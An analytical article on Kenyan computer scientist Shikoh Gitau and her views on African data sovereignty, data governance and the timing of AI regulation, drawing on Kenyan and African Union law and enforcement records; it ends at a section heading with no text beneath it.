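# Shikoh Gitau on data sovereignty and data governance in Africa

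## Who Shikoh Gitau is and what the dispute over African data is about

Shikoh Gitau (also written Cikū Gitaū) is a Kenyan computer scientist who founded and runs Qhala, a Nairobi company that helps governments and businesses move their work onto digital systems. She speaks and writes about who should control data on Africans, what the continent needs before it can use that data, and how far the law should restrict its use. Data sovereignty is the power of a people, state or community to decide how anyone collects, stores and uses data about them. Data governance is broader and covers the rules, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, hold, share and use data, and for what purposes.

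AI has made the subject pressing because developers train models on large collections of data, most of which has historically come from richer countries. The models may then work badly for people whom the data leaves out. In *Advancing the AI Frontier in the Global South through Quality Datasets*, Soy mentions a project in Senegal that uses skin images to detect cancer on black skin, addressing a gap left by models trained on white or brown skin. Closing such gaps requires African data, and the dispute is over who gathers it, where it goes and who makes money from it.

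### From mobile phones to data

Gitau did her doctoral research at the University of Cape Town on how people in low-income areas use the internet on their phones. Over thirteen weeks she made frequent half-day visits to eight seamstresses in Khayelitsha, a township outside Cape Town, who had never used a PC, and taught them to go online with phones they already owned. *After Access* (2010), by Gitau, Marsden and Donner, describes six kinds of obstacle the women met. Some were in the phones themselves. On one Samsung, for example, the browser was in a folder called "Fun", among the games. Other obstacles were in the online services. Several women typed in a PIN when a site asked for a password, a word they did not know in that sense. Google's mail service directed them to open an account on a computer. One woman's phone could not display the picture test on a registration page, and the error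 message directed her to use a desktop computer, which she did not have.

The researchers concluded that the builders of the mobile internet had largely assumed users would have a PC, or at least some experience of one. They did not think anyone had shut these women out on purpose. A study of eight women at one charity cannot show how common the trouble was, but it did reveal obstacles that a designer with a laptop would never meet. The researchers also imagined a service that would write a CV from a job seeker's answers to questions. Gitau went on to build something close to it. Her thesis, *Designing Ummeli a case for mediated design* (2013), documents months of work with semi-literate job seekers on a set of phone tools for writing CVs and applying for jobs.

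After three years at Google, she worked at the African Development Bank from January 2015 to August 2017, according to *Becoming Dr Shikoh Gitau*, a first-person account published by CIO Africa in May 2024. There she advised governments on using digital technology to deliver services. According to *Shikoh Gitau*, her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, this advice led to a Digital Government Blueprint adopted by Smart Africa, an alliance of African states. In September 2017 she joined the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom to help set up its innovation hub, Safaricom Alpha. When the hub closed, she had to dismiss her team. Jonathan Donner, who had supervised her doctorate, offered her a job or her first client, and she took the client.

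Business Daily's *Qhala's tailor-made tools digitise firms for future* (2022) says Gitau founded Qhala in 2019 with Nicholas Loki, a software engineer. Platform.coop's *Shikoh Gitau* dates her role there from January 2020, which fits better with her own account of working at Safaricom until that month. Within months the company was handling health data for the state, through a platform it built with the Ministry of Health and the University of Nairobi to collect and model data on Kenya's Covid-19 infections and deaths.

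Gitau connects her interest in data policy with this period. In the CIO Africa account, she recalls telling a conference in 2023 that "we don't have AI in Africa" because there was too little data to train models on. Later in the same account, she calls data the one advantage Africa can use, since "the rest of the world does not have data like Africa has". The two remarks are in tension unless she means that the continent produces plenty of information but little of it in a form developers can use. Soy makes that point about data from governments and private companies, but Gitau does not say it explicitly in the interview.

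She has also sat on the steering committee of the Lacuna Fund, which pays researchers to create or improve training data sets for places that existing collections cover poorly. The committee sets the fund's strategy and oversees its work. The Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre began the fund in 2020. By July 2025, when it passed to institutions in Africa and Latin America, Lacuna Fund (2025) counted more than 75 new data sets in agriculture, climate, health and languages with few digital records. The fund's *Guiding Principles* require open licences for data sets made with its money, to encourage responsible reuse. This rule bears directly on the dispute, because open data helps a student in Kampala who could never afford to collect it but may help a company in California just as much. For health data, the fund's new secretariat in Nairobi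 leans towards tiered access instead, with part of a data set public and the sensitive part reserved for verified researchers.

Her policy post is more recent than most of this work, or at least less documented. The Carnegie Endowment's *Shikoh Gitau* lists her as a nonresident scholar in its Technology and International Affairs Program. Carnegie is a Washington-based research institute that takes no institutional positions on public policy, so what its other scholars write about African data is not evidence of her views.

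### What Qhala sells

Qhala mostly sells advice and custom work. Metropol TV's *How Kenya's Qhala is Helping Govt Drive Digital Transformation* lists its services as consulting, innovation management, hackathons, policy workshops, training and platform development. Its customers are governments, businesses and development organisations. Safaricom, Kenya Airways and the insurer Britam have taken part in Qhala's iHelix programme, which pairs large companies with start-ups. The company has no outside investors and funds itself through projects and consulting fees. Its partners include the Gates Foundation and three large cloud providers (Huawei, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services).

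Gitau says clients need Qhala because "off-the-shelf solutions often ignore local context". This is the lesson of Khayelitsha, but it is also a sales pitch. Qhala earns money when ministries and companies build data systems, and Gitau argues in public that Africa needs them. Strict data rules would probably raise the cost of Qhala's work on projects like the Covid-19 platform. None of this makes her wrong, and people who have tried to assemble a country's health figures during an epidemic know things about missing data that a lawyer may not. But her claims about what such systems achieve need support from somebody who does not sell them. She also has a stake in the sector through Q-Ventures, a fund she co-founded, which has a portfolio of twelve early-stage ventures according to Africa Tech Summit's *Shikoh Gitau*.

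Qhala Trust shares the company's name but does different work, teaching officials about AI. Its *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* brings together classes the Trust ran for senior decision-makers, including policymakers and regulators, in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya between late 2025 and early 2026. The Trust therefore teaches some of the people who write the rules while the company seeks government customers. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records a one-month grant of $50,000 to the Trust in February 2026, for coordination and partnerships to support responsible AI in African countries.

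### Four questions inside "who owns African data"

The dispute is most intense over health data. On 4 December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a health cooperation framework in Washington, which comes with a data sharing agreement. Munga and Mosero (2026) argue in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* that American agreements of this kind must contend with national data protection laws to last. Devex's *Citizens will pay the price of health data* describes the wider pattern as an exchange of development funding for long-term access to health data. Some critics speak of data colonialism, the charge that foreign firms or states take data and labour from poorer countries and keep most of the gains. In *Health data is Kenya's new land*, the Kenyan health policy expert John Mwangi compares data to land and wants Kenyans to own it before it is gone.

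In a hypothetical case, a nurse at a clinic in Kisumu records a patient's symptoms, chest X-ray and diagnosis of tuberculosis. The clinic's software supplier keeps the record on a server in Frankfurt. Two years later, a foreign company uses it, along with many thousands of others, to train a model that reads X-rays, and sells the model to hospitals, including some in Kenya. Asking who owns the record could mean any of four things.

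One meaning of "ownership" is legal, where someone holds the record as property and has the right to sell it and keep others from using it. The patient, the clinic and the ministry might all try to claim it. Governments also use the word between themselves. According to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), the agreement with Washington has clauses protecting Kenya's data ownership and a clause under which Kenyan law prevails over American law if the two conflict. Those clauses concern one state's claim against another, while the patient in Kisumu has a different dispute, possibly with her own clinic.

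Some countries have data localisation rules, which require certain data to stay on machines inside the border. Local storage puts the machines within reach of local courts and inspectors, and it may bring business to local data centres, but it does not determine how the data is used. A ministry could let a foreign company train its model on files that never leave Nairobi, while a clinic could have sole access to a file stored in Frankfurt.

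Another question is whether the patient's consent covers training a model and, if not, whether a hospital or a ministry can agree on her behalf. She gave her details to get treated, so training a model is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the one for which the clinic collected the data. The answer depends largely on whether the company first de-identifies the record by removing names and other direct identifiers. Even then, a rare illness in a small village may still reveal who the patient is.

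The last issue is who benefits, and resolving the question of permission may not settle it. Every patient could consent and the company could obey every rule, yet Kenyan hospitals could still pay full price for a model that Kenyan patients helped to make. Mwangi proposes a royalty on products trained on Kenyan data. When a product earns more than a set amount, a share would go into a national fund for the communities the data came from. Gitau told CIO Africa that if AI companies ask for African data, Africans should ask for computing capacity on the continent and training for their young people in return. She did not say who would do the asking. It might be governments, companies such as Qhala or the patients themselves, and each would negotiate different terms.

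### Three legal texts

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is the law that applies directly to the Kisumu case. It binds public bodies and private firms, including foreign ones that process personal data of people located in Kenya. The official text, Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019), sets up a Data Commissioner who keeps a register of those who handle data, investigates complaints and can impose fines. Anyone who collects personal data must do so for explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. People have a right to know how others use their data, to see it, to object, and to have false or misleading data corrected or deleted. Health status counts as sensitive personal data. As a general principle, personal data may not leave the country without proof of adequate safeguards or the person's consent. Section 48, as reproduced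 in ICT Policy Africa's *Data Protection* (2019), requires the sender to give the Commissioner proof of safeguards or qualify for an exception, such as a transfer necessary for a contract. The Commissioner's office issued further guidance on such transfers in April 2026.

The Act's purposes, principles and list of rights concern privacy and processing. They do not mention ownership or address how anyone should share the profits. The Act also covers only data about identifiable people. It distinguishes anonymisation, after which nobody can identify the person, from pseudonymisation, where a separately stored key still links the data to them. If the company in the example had truly anonymised its X-rays, most of the patient's rights would no longer apply, and the question of who gains would remain unanswered.

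The Malabo Convention, or African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, is a treaty on cybercrime, electronic commerce and the collection, storage and processing of personal data. African Union members adopted it in 2014, but it came into force only on 8 June 2023, after Mauritania became the required fifteenth state to ratify it, as Okolo recounts in *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa*. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, and the rest of the Union's 55 members may use it as a model.

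The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework is non-binding guidance for governments that are drafting or revising their rules on data. It covers privacy, the data economy and the movement of data between African countries. Okolo judges that neither the framework nor the convention has been widely adopted, so regulation depends mostly on national law. By her count, 38 of the 55 member states had a data protection law in 2024, but the quality of these laws varied widely. Kenya's regulator is among the more active, and in 2023 it fined four companies a total of more than 14 million shillings. Okolo adds that there is little information on whether offenders across the continent pay their fines.

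### Which words are Gitau's

Gitau's public record on data consists of interviews, talks, a 2024 policy paper and an opinion article on AI regulation. She has not written a book or a long treatise on the subject. DS-I Africa's *Dr Shikoh Gitau* lists her as a speaker at the Data for Health in Africa meeting in Accra in August 2025. The interviews are mostly about her career and her company. One of them, *Building Global Tech Solutions from Kenya* (Jahangeer and Gitau, 2026), covers her upbringing and her work on health, employment, digital governance and AI.

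These sources differ in how reliably they show Gitau's own views. A direct quotation or an article under her name alone is good evidence of her opinion, though people speak loosely in interviews, as with the two remarks about how much data Africa has. A co-authored work such as *After Access* shows what she was willing to sign, but outsiders can't tell which sentences came from her. Publications by Qhala or Qhala Trust show what those organisations teach and promote. The complaint in a Qhala Trust brief that the global AI business pushes African countries to the periphery is the Trust's statement, and can be attributed to Gitau only where she has made the same point herself.

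## Sovereignty as the ability to build: Gitau's case for African data systems

In a 2024 interview with the futurist Ross Dawson, Gitau described sovereignty as being in charge of your own future and not letting other people define your context. Her definition is broader than the usual sense of data sovereignty and does not refer to legal title or the location of servers. The most natural reading is that people are sovereign when they can decide what to build and then build it.

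If Kenya's health ministry owned every chest X-ray in the country and stored them all in Nairobi, but employed nobody who could train a model on them, it would still have to buy its software abroad, from a company with its own assumptions about the typical patient. Kenya would then have very little sovereignty in Gitau's sense. A Kenyan team that rented computing in Frankfurt and built its own X-ray reader would have a good deal more, though the provider could still raise its prices. The Nation's *Why Africa must avoid the pitfall of data colonialism* makes a similar criticism of the health agreement with Washington, under which Kenya keeps ownership of its data without any guarantee of technology transfer.

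United Nations University's *Africa's Next Move* also treats data sovereignty as an ability: to gather trustworthy information about your own economy, keep control of it and act on it. Melody Musoni, a policy officer at the think tank ECDPM, instead defines digital sovereignty as a state's control over the digital infrastructure and data in its territory, wherever the data is hosted (*Melody Musoni*, Global Economic Governance Programme interview). Gitau's definition does not mention the state or make clear whose future is at stake. A country, a company and a village could each take charge of its own future at the others' expense. This may be reading too much into a remark in an interview, but it is the clearest definition she has given.

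### Four components

Gitau's account of what building requires comes from a framework that Qubit Hub, an AI research lab incubated by Qhala, set out in a policy paper in February 2024. The lab names itself as the author and thanks Gitau as one of nine contributors. A month later, Gitau and Kitonga (2024) listed the same four components in *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa*: data sets and data systems, digital infrastructure, talent, and AI markets. The lab calls these the "four horsemen". Both texts use the framework to argue that AI regulation should wait.

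Gitau and Kitonga complain that the African data developers need is often unavailable, hard to access, inconsistent or irrelevant. Some African groups have started to produce machine-readable material, including Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, and Kencorpus, a project that collects Kenyan language data. Gitau and Kitonga think the task is too large for such groups without serious public money.

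The lab's researchers define infrastructure as data centres, internet connections and chips. They counted 95 data centres in Africa out of 5,065 worldwide, or under 2 percent, though the continent has about 17 percent of the world's people. In January 2023 about 43 percent of Africans used the internet, compared with 66 percent of people globally. The passage on chips is the weakest part of the paper. It relies on two Kenyan firms, one making semiconductors and the other assembling circuit boards, and neither is close to producing the processors used to train large models. Gitau and Kitonga leave chipmaking out of their article.

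Very few African institutions offered courses in AI or machine learning in 2024, so students had to relocate or study remotely. The two writers want good courses in each country and more women taking them. The policy paper also discusses a more modest kind of work, data labelling, in which people tag images or text so that a model can learn from them. It compares this work to India's call centres and suggests it could pay up to $700 a month.

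The products also need buyers. African start-ups of every kind raised about $3 billion in venture capital in 2023, the year Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in one American AI company, Anthropic. Gitau and Kitonga ask whether AI products in Africa can make a profit, given the limited data and weak infrastructure, and they leave the question open.

A start-up building a voice service for clinics in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, would need all four. It could not use its recordings without the computing power to train a model on them, or use that computing power without engineers. It would also need clinics to buy the service, or the engineers would leave for London. Patients' calls could then supply recordings for a better version, if the patients agree. A shortage of any one component can stop the project. But the framework does not rank the components or say how much of each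 is enough, so it would not help a minister who can fund only one decide whether to buy processors or pay lecturers.

Gitau's list also omits governance and data ownership, which others regard as part of sovereignty. Ndemo and Ragnet (2025), in *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, include both alongside infrastructure and human capital, which are on Gitau's list. Qhala's staff have since moved partway toward this broader view. The 2026 Qhala Trust brief on ethical AI governance has six pillars, with governance and investment added. Wamicha (2026), in *Inclusive AI Governance*, a second brief for the Trust, keeps most of the old components as "institutional enablers" and adds principles and safeguards on top of them. Both briefs treat AI rules as part of building, whereas the 2024 texts put them afterwards.

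### The neighbour's tree

Gitau distinguishes data sets from data systems. By "data set" she means what the world has recorded, and by "data system" she means how people use data in their local context. An engineer would take "data system" to mean databases and the software around them. Gitau's example to Dawson was giving directions by a neighbour's tree.

Suppose a woman outside Nakuru tells a delivery rider to turn left at Kamau's tree. A mapping company might have recorded the junction's coordinates, the road number and a tree. It would probably not have recorded that Kamau lives three plots down, that everyone means the big fig and not the saplings by his gate, or that people kept using the name for years after he cut the fig down. A local rider knows this, but software that relies on the map alone would send him to the wrong tree or fail to find the place.

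The lab's policy paper argues that words, phrases and objects take their meaning from history and context, and warns that a Western approach to collecting and processing data could strip that meaning out. It calls for coordination over how people collect, divide, label and store the data. Much of this depends on who labels the data. A worker on another continent might tag the woman's sentence "tree", while someone from the area would tag it "junction, third plot before Kamau's house".

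This happens outside Africa too. People in rural Ireland, for example, give directions by pubs that closed decades ago. Much of this local knowledge could be recorded in a data set, including what residents call each place and when they last used that name. But the names keep changing, so anyone who maintains the data, including a foreign company that has copied it, has to keep going back to the residents. This is the best link between the tree and Gitau's idea of sovereignty, although she has not drawn it herself in public.

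She made much the same complaint two years later. Data2X's *Rethinking AI* (2026), a summary of a January podcast episode with her, describes AI models that handle even Swahili badly, missing its idioms and tone. The wording is Data2X's, so the summary is weaker evidence of her views than a transcript.

### Missing people and taken data

Gitau complains that Africans are missing from AI data. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after users found that it depicted white historical figures as non-white. Gitau and Kitonga open their article with an investor's complaint that Gemini would barely acknowledge white people. They write that many Black people saw the episode as poetic justice after a long history of censorship and erasure. Gitau also spoke to Dawson of being "erased". The lab's policy paper gives examples of the more common failure, including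 an image generator that could not produce a picture of a Black doctor treating a white child.

Doreen Abiero, Qhala's policy lead, wrote the Qhala Trust brief on ethical AI governance, drawing on the Trust's classes for officials. She too describes models that fail Africans because their training data came from elsewhere. She also accuses global technology firms of "AI colonialism", by which she means exploiting African data and labour without a fair return. Her evidence is mostly about low-paid workers who label data for Western models and seldom benefit from the finished product. She names no company or data set to support her claim that firms exploit African data.

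The two complaints call for different remedies. If Africans are missing from the data, the remedy is to record more of African life and let developers train on it, but this makes matters worse if firms are taking data without paying fairly, until someone changes the terms. Data labelling shows the difference. In 2024 the lab's researchers saw it as a route to mass employment, though they also condemned the treatment of Kenyans who had done moderation and training work on OpenAI's models. Abiero treats the same kind of work as part of the extraction, and she wants governments to require fair pay, contracts and management throughout the subcontracting chain.

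Both complaints can still be true of one country, because they may concern different data. Kenyan farmers may be nearly absent from the text used to train a chatbot, yet recorded in detail by the apps they use for farming. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* describes how data from hundreds of thousands of smallholders ends up on platforms such as DigiFarm and KAOP, where insurers, lenders and others can use it. The farmers may then have to pay for advice based on that data. The article attributes this to foreign control, but DigiFarm is a Safaricom product and KAOP belongs to a Kenyan state research body. An argument aimed only at foreigners would miss that farmers can lose out just as easily to a company in Nairobi.

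Gitau herself is not known to have publicly accused foreign firms of extracting African data. The American Bazaar's report on her "Regulating AI" podcast appearance covers her comments on mobile money, healthcare and rules that leave room for innovation, but includes nothing on extraction. The closest she comes is in comments to CIO Africa, where she proposed exchanging data for computing capacity and training, which sets terms for sharing data more than it accuses anyone of taking it.

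### Machines in Nairobi

Abiero puts Africa's share of the world's high-performance computing at under 1 percent, with the United States and China holding nearly 90 percent. She calls for local data centres to reduce dependence on foreign providers. The "under 1 percent" figure is common in this debate but does not always refer to the same thing. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025) uses it both for data-centre capacity and for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The same report puts the continent's total at fewer than 1,000 GPUs but also describes a delivery of 3,000 to a site in South Africa by June 2025, so either the total was out of date or the delivery was late. Africa is very short of computing on any of these measures, but the exact fraction is unreliable.

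Qhala's own response is to share existing resources through Qubit Hub, a facility it launched in Nairobi in September 2025 with the cloud company Angani and the data company Amini AI. The hub offers free computing, local storage and prepared data sets, and one of its projects is to digitise 66 years of Nation Media archives. In May 2026 the partners agreed to house the hub in iXAfrica's data centre in Nairobi. Qhala leads on research, Amini AI on data and computing infrastructure, and Angani on local cloud capacity (TechArena, 2026). Gitau said the partners were "solving for compute, talent and community", according to iAfrica.

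She had been more relaxed about location in 2024, when she accepted in the Dawson interview that Africa would rely on cloud computing, meaning machines rented over the internet. In their article, she and Kitonga object to the price of cloud services but do not mention their foreign ownership. This fits her definition, since a team that rents machines can still decide what to build. It also suits Qhala, whose partners include large foreign cloud providers.

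Many governments want more than that. In another interview, *Motolani Agbebi Peltola*, published by the Global Economic Governance Programme, the Tampere University lecturer says a growing number of African states are adopting data localisation rules. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the launch of a GPU facility in the country in November 2025 that no country should "outsource its intelligence", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya unveils region's first GPU-Powered AI infrastructure*. The lab's 2024 paper gives the legal case for keeping data nearby, which is that African policymakers may have little authority over Africans' health and financial records when companies handle them in a place like Ireland.

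But moving the machines does not settle who controls them. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, describes Huawei as a key player in Africa's data-centre market that has repeatedly offered to help governments achieve data sovereignty. A ministry that accepts may end up depending on a different foreign supplier. ACTS's *Data was never free* points to another problem, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American authorities to compel technology companies to hand over data. The Act applies to data a company controls even when it is stored outside the United States. If the clinic in Kisumu moved its tuberculosis records from Frankfurt to an American firm's data centre in Nairobi, Kenyan courts could obtain them more easily, but American authorities might still be able to make the firm hand them over.

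The objection is correct but incomplete. Control depends less on where the servers are than on who holds the encryption keys, who can log in as administrator and whether the customer can afford to switch providers. Some governments are even considering storing data abroad. Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026) mentions data embassies, which are servers in another country that remain under the home state's law. Local machines are easier to inspect, and they give the people who run them practice. If sovereignty is the ability to build, as Gitau defines it, that practice may be their main value, and it is a better argument for the Qubit Hub than its location.

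Data centres need a lot of water and money. Abiero notes that a typical mid-sized centre can use 1.4 million litres of water a day. Few African states can afford large clusters alone, so she suggests that countries share pools of computing. Such pools conflict with strict localisation, because a Ugandan hospital could not send its records to a cluster in Nairobi if Ugandan law kept them in the country. Abiero asks for investment in local centres but does not propose a legal duty to use them, and Gitau has no known public position on such a duty. Computing based in Africa can also involve foreign money. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education-dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announces a large GPU cluster for African researchers under a £58 million programme funded by Britain and Canada.

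### Who may speak for a community

In the January 2026 episode, Gitau drew on Ubuntu, the ethical idea often put as "I am because we are". Data2X summarises her as saying that AI built in individualistic cultures doesn't reflect the way many Africans think and solve problems together, and that it should reflect "combined intelligence", meaning knowledge spread across families, communities and networks. Directions that rely on the neighbour's tree are a good example, since no single person knows everything they mean.

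This is a claim about where knowledge is found, and it does not establish that the community has a right to decide who may use that knowledge, much less that any particular person can decide for the community. Abiero goes further, reporting a view from the Trust's Nairobi class that data is a communal resource, managed for the whole of society and not for private owners. That view would count against a company that wanted exclusive rights to a village's data, but the company still would not know whose permission to seek.

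Other proposals include community ownership of data, which speakers called for at an AI summit in Abuja in November 2025, according to TechCabal's *Delve into AI* (2025). Qubit Hub suggests data cooperatives, through which farmers or patients would own their data together and share the profits. A cooperative has a list of members who can vote, but the model works less well for a language such as Dholuo, which has speakers in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania and no body that can sign for all of them. Researchers on African languages face a related tension because they need open and representative data but also want to preserve the agency of the communities that supply it, according to Okorie and Marivate's *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (2024). Wamicha recommends public consultation, which lets people give their views but not veto a decision.

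Members of a community also disagree with each other, and the people who speak for it tend to be those who already have standing. Suppose a village council agrees to let a company use the local clinic's records, and a woman with HIV objects because her neighbours could work out which record is hers. The council can appeal to the common good, but Kenya's Data Protection Act gives the right to object to the woman, not the council. Ubuntu could support either side, since a community that cares for its members might put her safety ahead of the benefit to everyone else. Gitau has not said publicly which side should prevail.

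## Is existing privacy law enough? Gitau's case against early AI regulation

When Gitau and Kitonga published their article on 27 March 2024, the United States, China and the European Union had all recently written rules for AI. They accept that Africa will regulate AI too, but think it should wait. They argue that regulation needs a working industry and the means to enforce rules, and that most African countries had almost none of either. In their view, strict rules at that stage would stifle innovation and distract governments from the shortages of data, computing, skills and customers that held developers back. They considered existing privacy and data protection frameworks "sufficient guardrails" for now.

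The policy paper that Qubit Hub circulated a month earlier makes the same case for delay but does not claim that privacy law is enough. It leaves a review of Africa's existing data rules to a later article. Gitau and Kitonga then called those rules sufficient without naming an African law or regulator. They also don't make clear how much regulation they would accept. They oppose "hard-core" rules and say guardrails should not be so limiting that they stifle innovation, which hardly anyone would dispute. Their wording might well allow a short law on police use of face recognition.

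### Would early rules hold Africa back?

The worry about foreign rules is reasonable for small local firms. A four-person company in Kigali cannot produce the paperwork that a large American one can. But Munga and Quansah (2025) point out in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* that most of the AI used in Africa is imported. Police who use a foreign face-recognition system can arrest the wrong person even in a country with no AI start-ups. Gitau and Kitonga write as if regulation would fall mainly on African builders, but a government could put duties on whoever sells such systems to the state and leave small developers alone.

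The lab's paper defends waiting with the example of M-PESA, the mobile money service that Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007. Existing rules governed it for years, and specific ones came only after it had grown very large. By 2023 it had about 56.7 million customers. The lab counts this late regulation among the main reasons for M-PESA's quick success. But this is only one case, chosen because it went well, and nobody knows how tighter rules would have affected it. The delay may also have caused harm. Loan apps grew up around mobile money, and Kenya had no data protection law until 2019. According to Okolo, harassment by such apps was among the abuses that the country's regulator fined in 2023.

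Rules can also help an industry grow. Kaberi (2024) shared the lab's paper with a Kenyan technology policy mailing list in *Should we regulate AI in Africa?*, and one admiring reader replied that some dominant firms were holding data they had no interest in using. The reader wanted incentives for these firms to share it with smaller players. If incentives failed, a legal duty to share the data might help a start-up more than a grant would.

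Gitau also argues that Africa's need for AI is urgent. On the "Regulating AI" podcast she complained that people elsewhere talk about AI "as if it's a nice-to-have", while for Africans "it's a matter of life and death", as The American Bazaar reported. Her reasoning seems to be that Europe can more easily regulate first, since a European patient waiting for a new diagnostic tool can usually see a doctor meanwhile, while a patient in rural Turkana may have nobody to see. But such high stakes are also a reason for care, because a tool that misses tuberculosis does more harm in a clinic with no radiologist than in a hospital where someone checks its work. Gitau appears to recognise this, since on the same podcast she said "We don't know where this technology is taking us" and stressed the need for measures to protect human life.

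### How far the privacy laws reach

Of the 38 African data protection laws that Okolo counted in 2024, 15 were less than five years old. When the article appeared, at least 17 countries had no general privacy law to serve as a guardrail. Ethiopia, Africa's second most populous country, passed its law four months later.

Coverage has improved since then. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 44 countries with a data protection law and 37 with an operational data protection authority as of April 2026. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) gives 45 and 39, using figures from the stablecoin company Yellow Card. By either count, about ten countries still have no such law, and several others have one but no working authority to enforce it.

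Enforcement of privacy law was weak in 2024. Okolo describes a breach of Nigeria's national identity system that left people's records for sale online at 100 naira each, or about six US cents. By July, it was unclear what the regulator had done about it. She also found that offenders across the continent often ignored enforcement notices.

Tech Hive Advisory's *The Year of the Teeth* (2025) describes the following year as the moment African data laws started to bite. In July 2025 Uganda won the first criminal conviction under its data law, and a director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent. Nigeria fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000, and has also fined Meta $220 million, according to Raji's *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (2026). In mid-2026 Angola fined one technology company $505,000, and Kenya's High Court ordered Safaricom,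 Gitau's former employer, to pay 9.9 million shillings in damages for violating the privacy of 11 subscribers. Both cases appear in Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*.

The same update reports that Niger's government dissolved the data protection authority and handed its work to two ministries. One of them, the interior ministry, will now help oversee the state's own use of data. In IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*, Bridget Andere, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, blames poor implementation of African data protection laws on the authorities' lack of independence and the number of exemptions in the laws.

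Most of the penalties with a published reason concern familiar abuses, such as marketing without permission or careless security. They give little indication of whether a regulator could deal with a company that trains a model on people's records. In the most relevant case, Kenya's High Court in 2026 suspended an AI-assisted teleradiology platform, a service for reading medical scans remotely, over alleged breaches of health, digital health and data protection laws. Gitau could cite this as evidence that a court can stop an AI product without an AI statute, but a suspension under existing law can hurt a young company as badly as the regulation she warned about.

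### Consent and purpose when the data trains a model

Suppose a shopkeeper in Eldoret gives a loan app access to her mobile money records. If the lender relies on her consent, she must know what she is agreeing to, and she can usually change her mind. A purpose limit restricts what the lender may do even after she has agreed. It can use the records to judge her application but not pass them to a political campaign. African laws contain versions of both rules. Egypt's law, for example, requires consent before processing and lets people withdraw it. Tanzania's law allows an organisation to collect personal data only if this is necessary and serves a lawful purpose, according to Ambrock's *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle*.

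Now the lender uses her records, along with a million others, to train a credit-scoring model, which it licenses to banks. The lender can argue that scoring loans is close to the purpose she agreed to, and she can reply that she wanted a loan and never agreed to help build a product. Someone has to judge whether purpose limits allow this use, and few African regulators have had to decide such a case.

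The lender could avoid the argument by adding a clause about AI to its terms of service. Okolo describes how the video-call company Zoom did this in March 2023 and then, after a public backlash in August, promised not to train models on such data without customers' consent. Meta introduced similar clauses and, where data protection law was weak, gave users no way to opt out. Even a clear clause would make little difference to the shopkeeper, who needs the money today and will agree to whatever is on the screen.

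Withdrawing consent also becomes harder. The lender can delete her records from its database, but the model has already been trained on them, and reliably removing their influence may mean training it again. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, made roughly this point at a session of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, saying that once a system has trained on data, you can never get the information back (session transcript, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025).

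Some harms involve no misuse of personal data. A herder in Garissa who has never used the app might apply to one of the banks and be refused, because the model was trained on shopkeepers' data and treats his irregular income as a bad sign. His data was not in the training set, so nobody breached his privacy by building the model. Nigeria's law would at least let him object to an automated decision, but that right does not oblige anyone to check beforehand whether the model works for herders. This is a serious problem for Gitau's argument, because she publicly complains about models that fail the people missing from their data, and privacy law does little about such failures.

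### Stronger regulators or a new law

Gitau is not known to have answered this criticism, but she could answer part of it well. A regulator that cannot enforce existing law needs money, staff and independence, which a second statute does not provide. In allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the Senegalese parliamentarian Abdoulaye Tall asks for this kind of help for Africa's data protection authorities. Mozambique, Rwanda and Tanzania are setting up separate AI authorities, which will probably compete with existing regulators for the same few lawyers and engineers. South Africa's experience also supports her warning about haste. The government withdrew a draft AI policy after it turned out to contain references made up by an AI system.

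Nigeria is trying a simpler approach. Its Senate has begun reviewing the Data Protection Act in light of new technology, and the regulator is considering amendments to cover AI. The amendments would give the existing regulator more to enforce without creating a second authority.

Kenya is considering a separate law, the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, which sorts systems by risk, according to The Standard's *Right policy will make AI real tool for development in Africa*. Spill's *AI regulation in Africa* criticises the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills for taking this approach from the European Union, and adds that Africa's first data protection laws also drew on European models. Ambrock likewise finds that African privacy laws largely follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If European rules suit Africa badly, that criticism should also apply to the privacy laws Gitau and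 Kitonga rely on. But if those laws work well enough, a European origin is not much of an argument against an AI law.

CIPESA's *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap* sounds closer to Gitau's position, but it criticizes the Kenyan bill for covering too little. The bill has no mechanism to oversee recommendation algorithms like the one on TikTok that spread election disinformation in Kenya in 2022. A better-funded data commissioner would not have clear power over those algorithms either. Kenya's government also seems to think its data law is too narrow, since a 2026 draft policy would extend regulation to non-personal data.

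Stronger regulators would solve the enforcement problem but not the gaps in what the law covers. Those gaps justify some narrow duties, such as testing a system on the people it will affect before a ministry buys it, but they don't justify copying the EU's AI Act. A government could introduce these duties without waiting for a local industry to mature.

### What Qhala's staff and Gitau have said since

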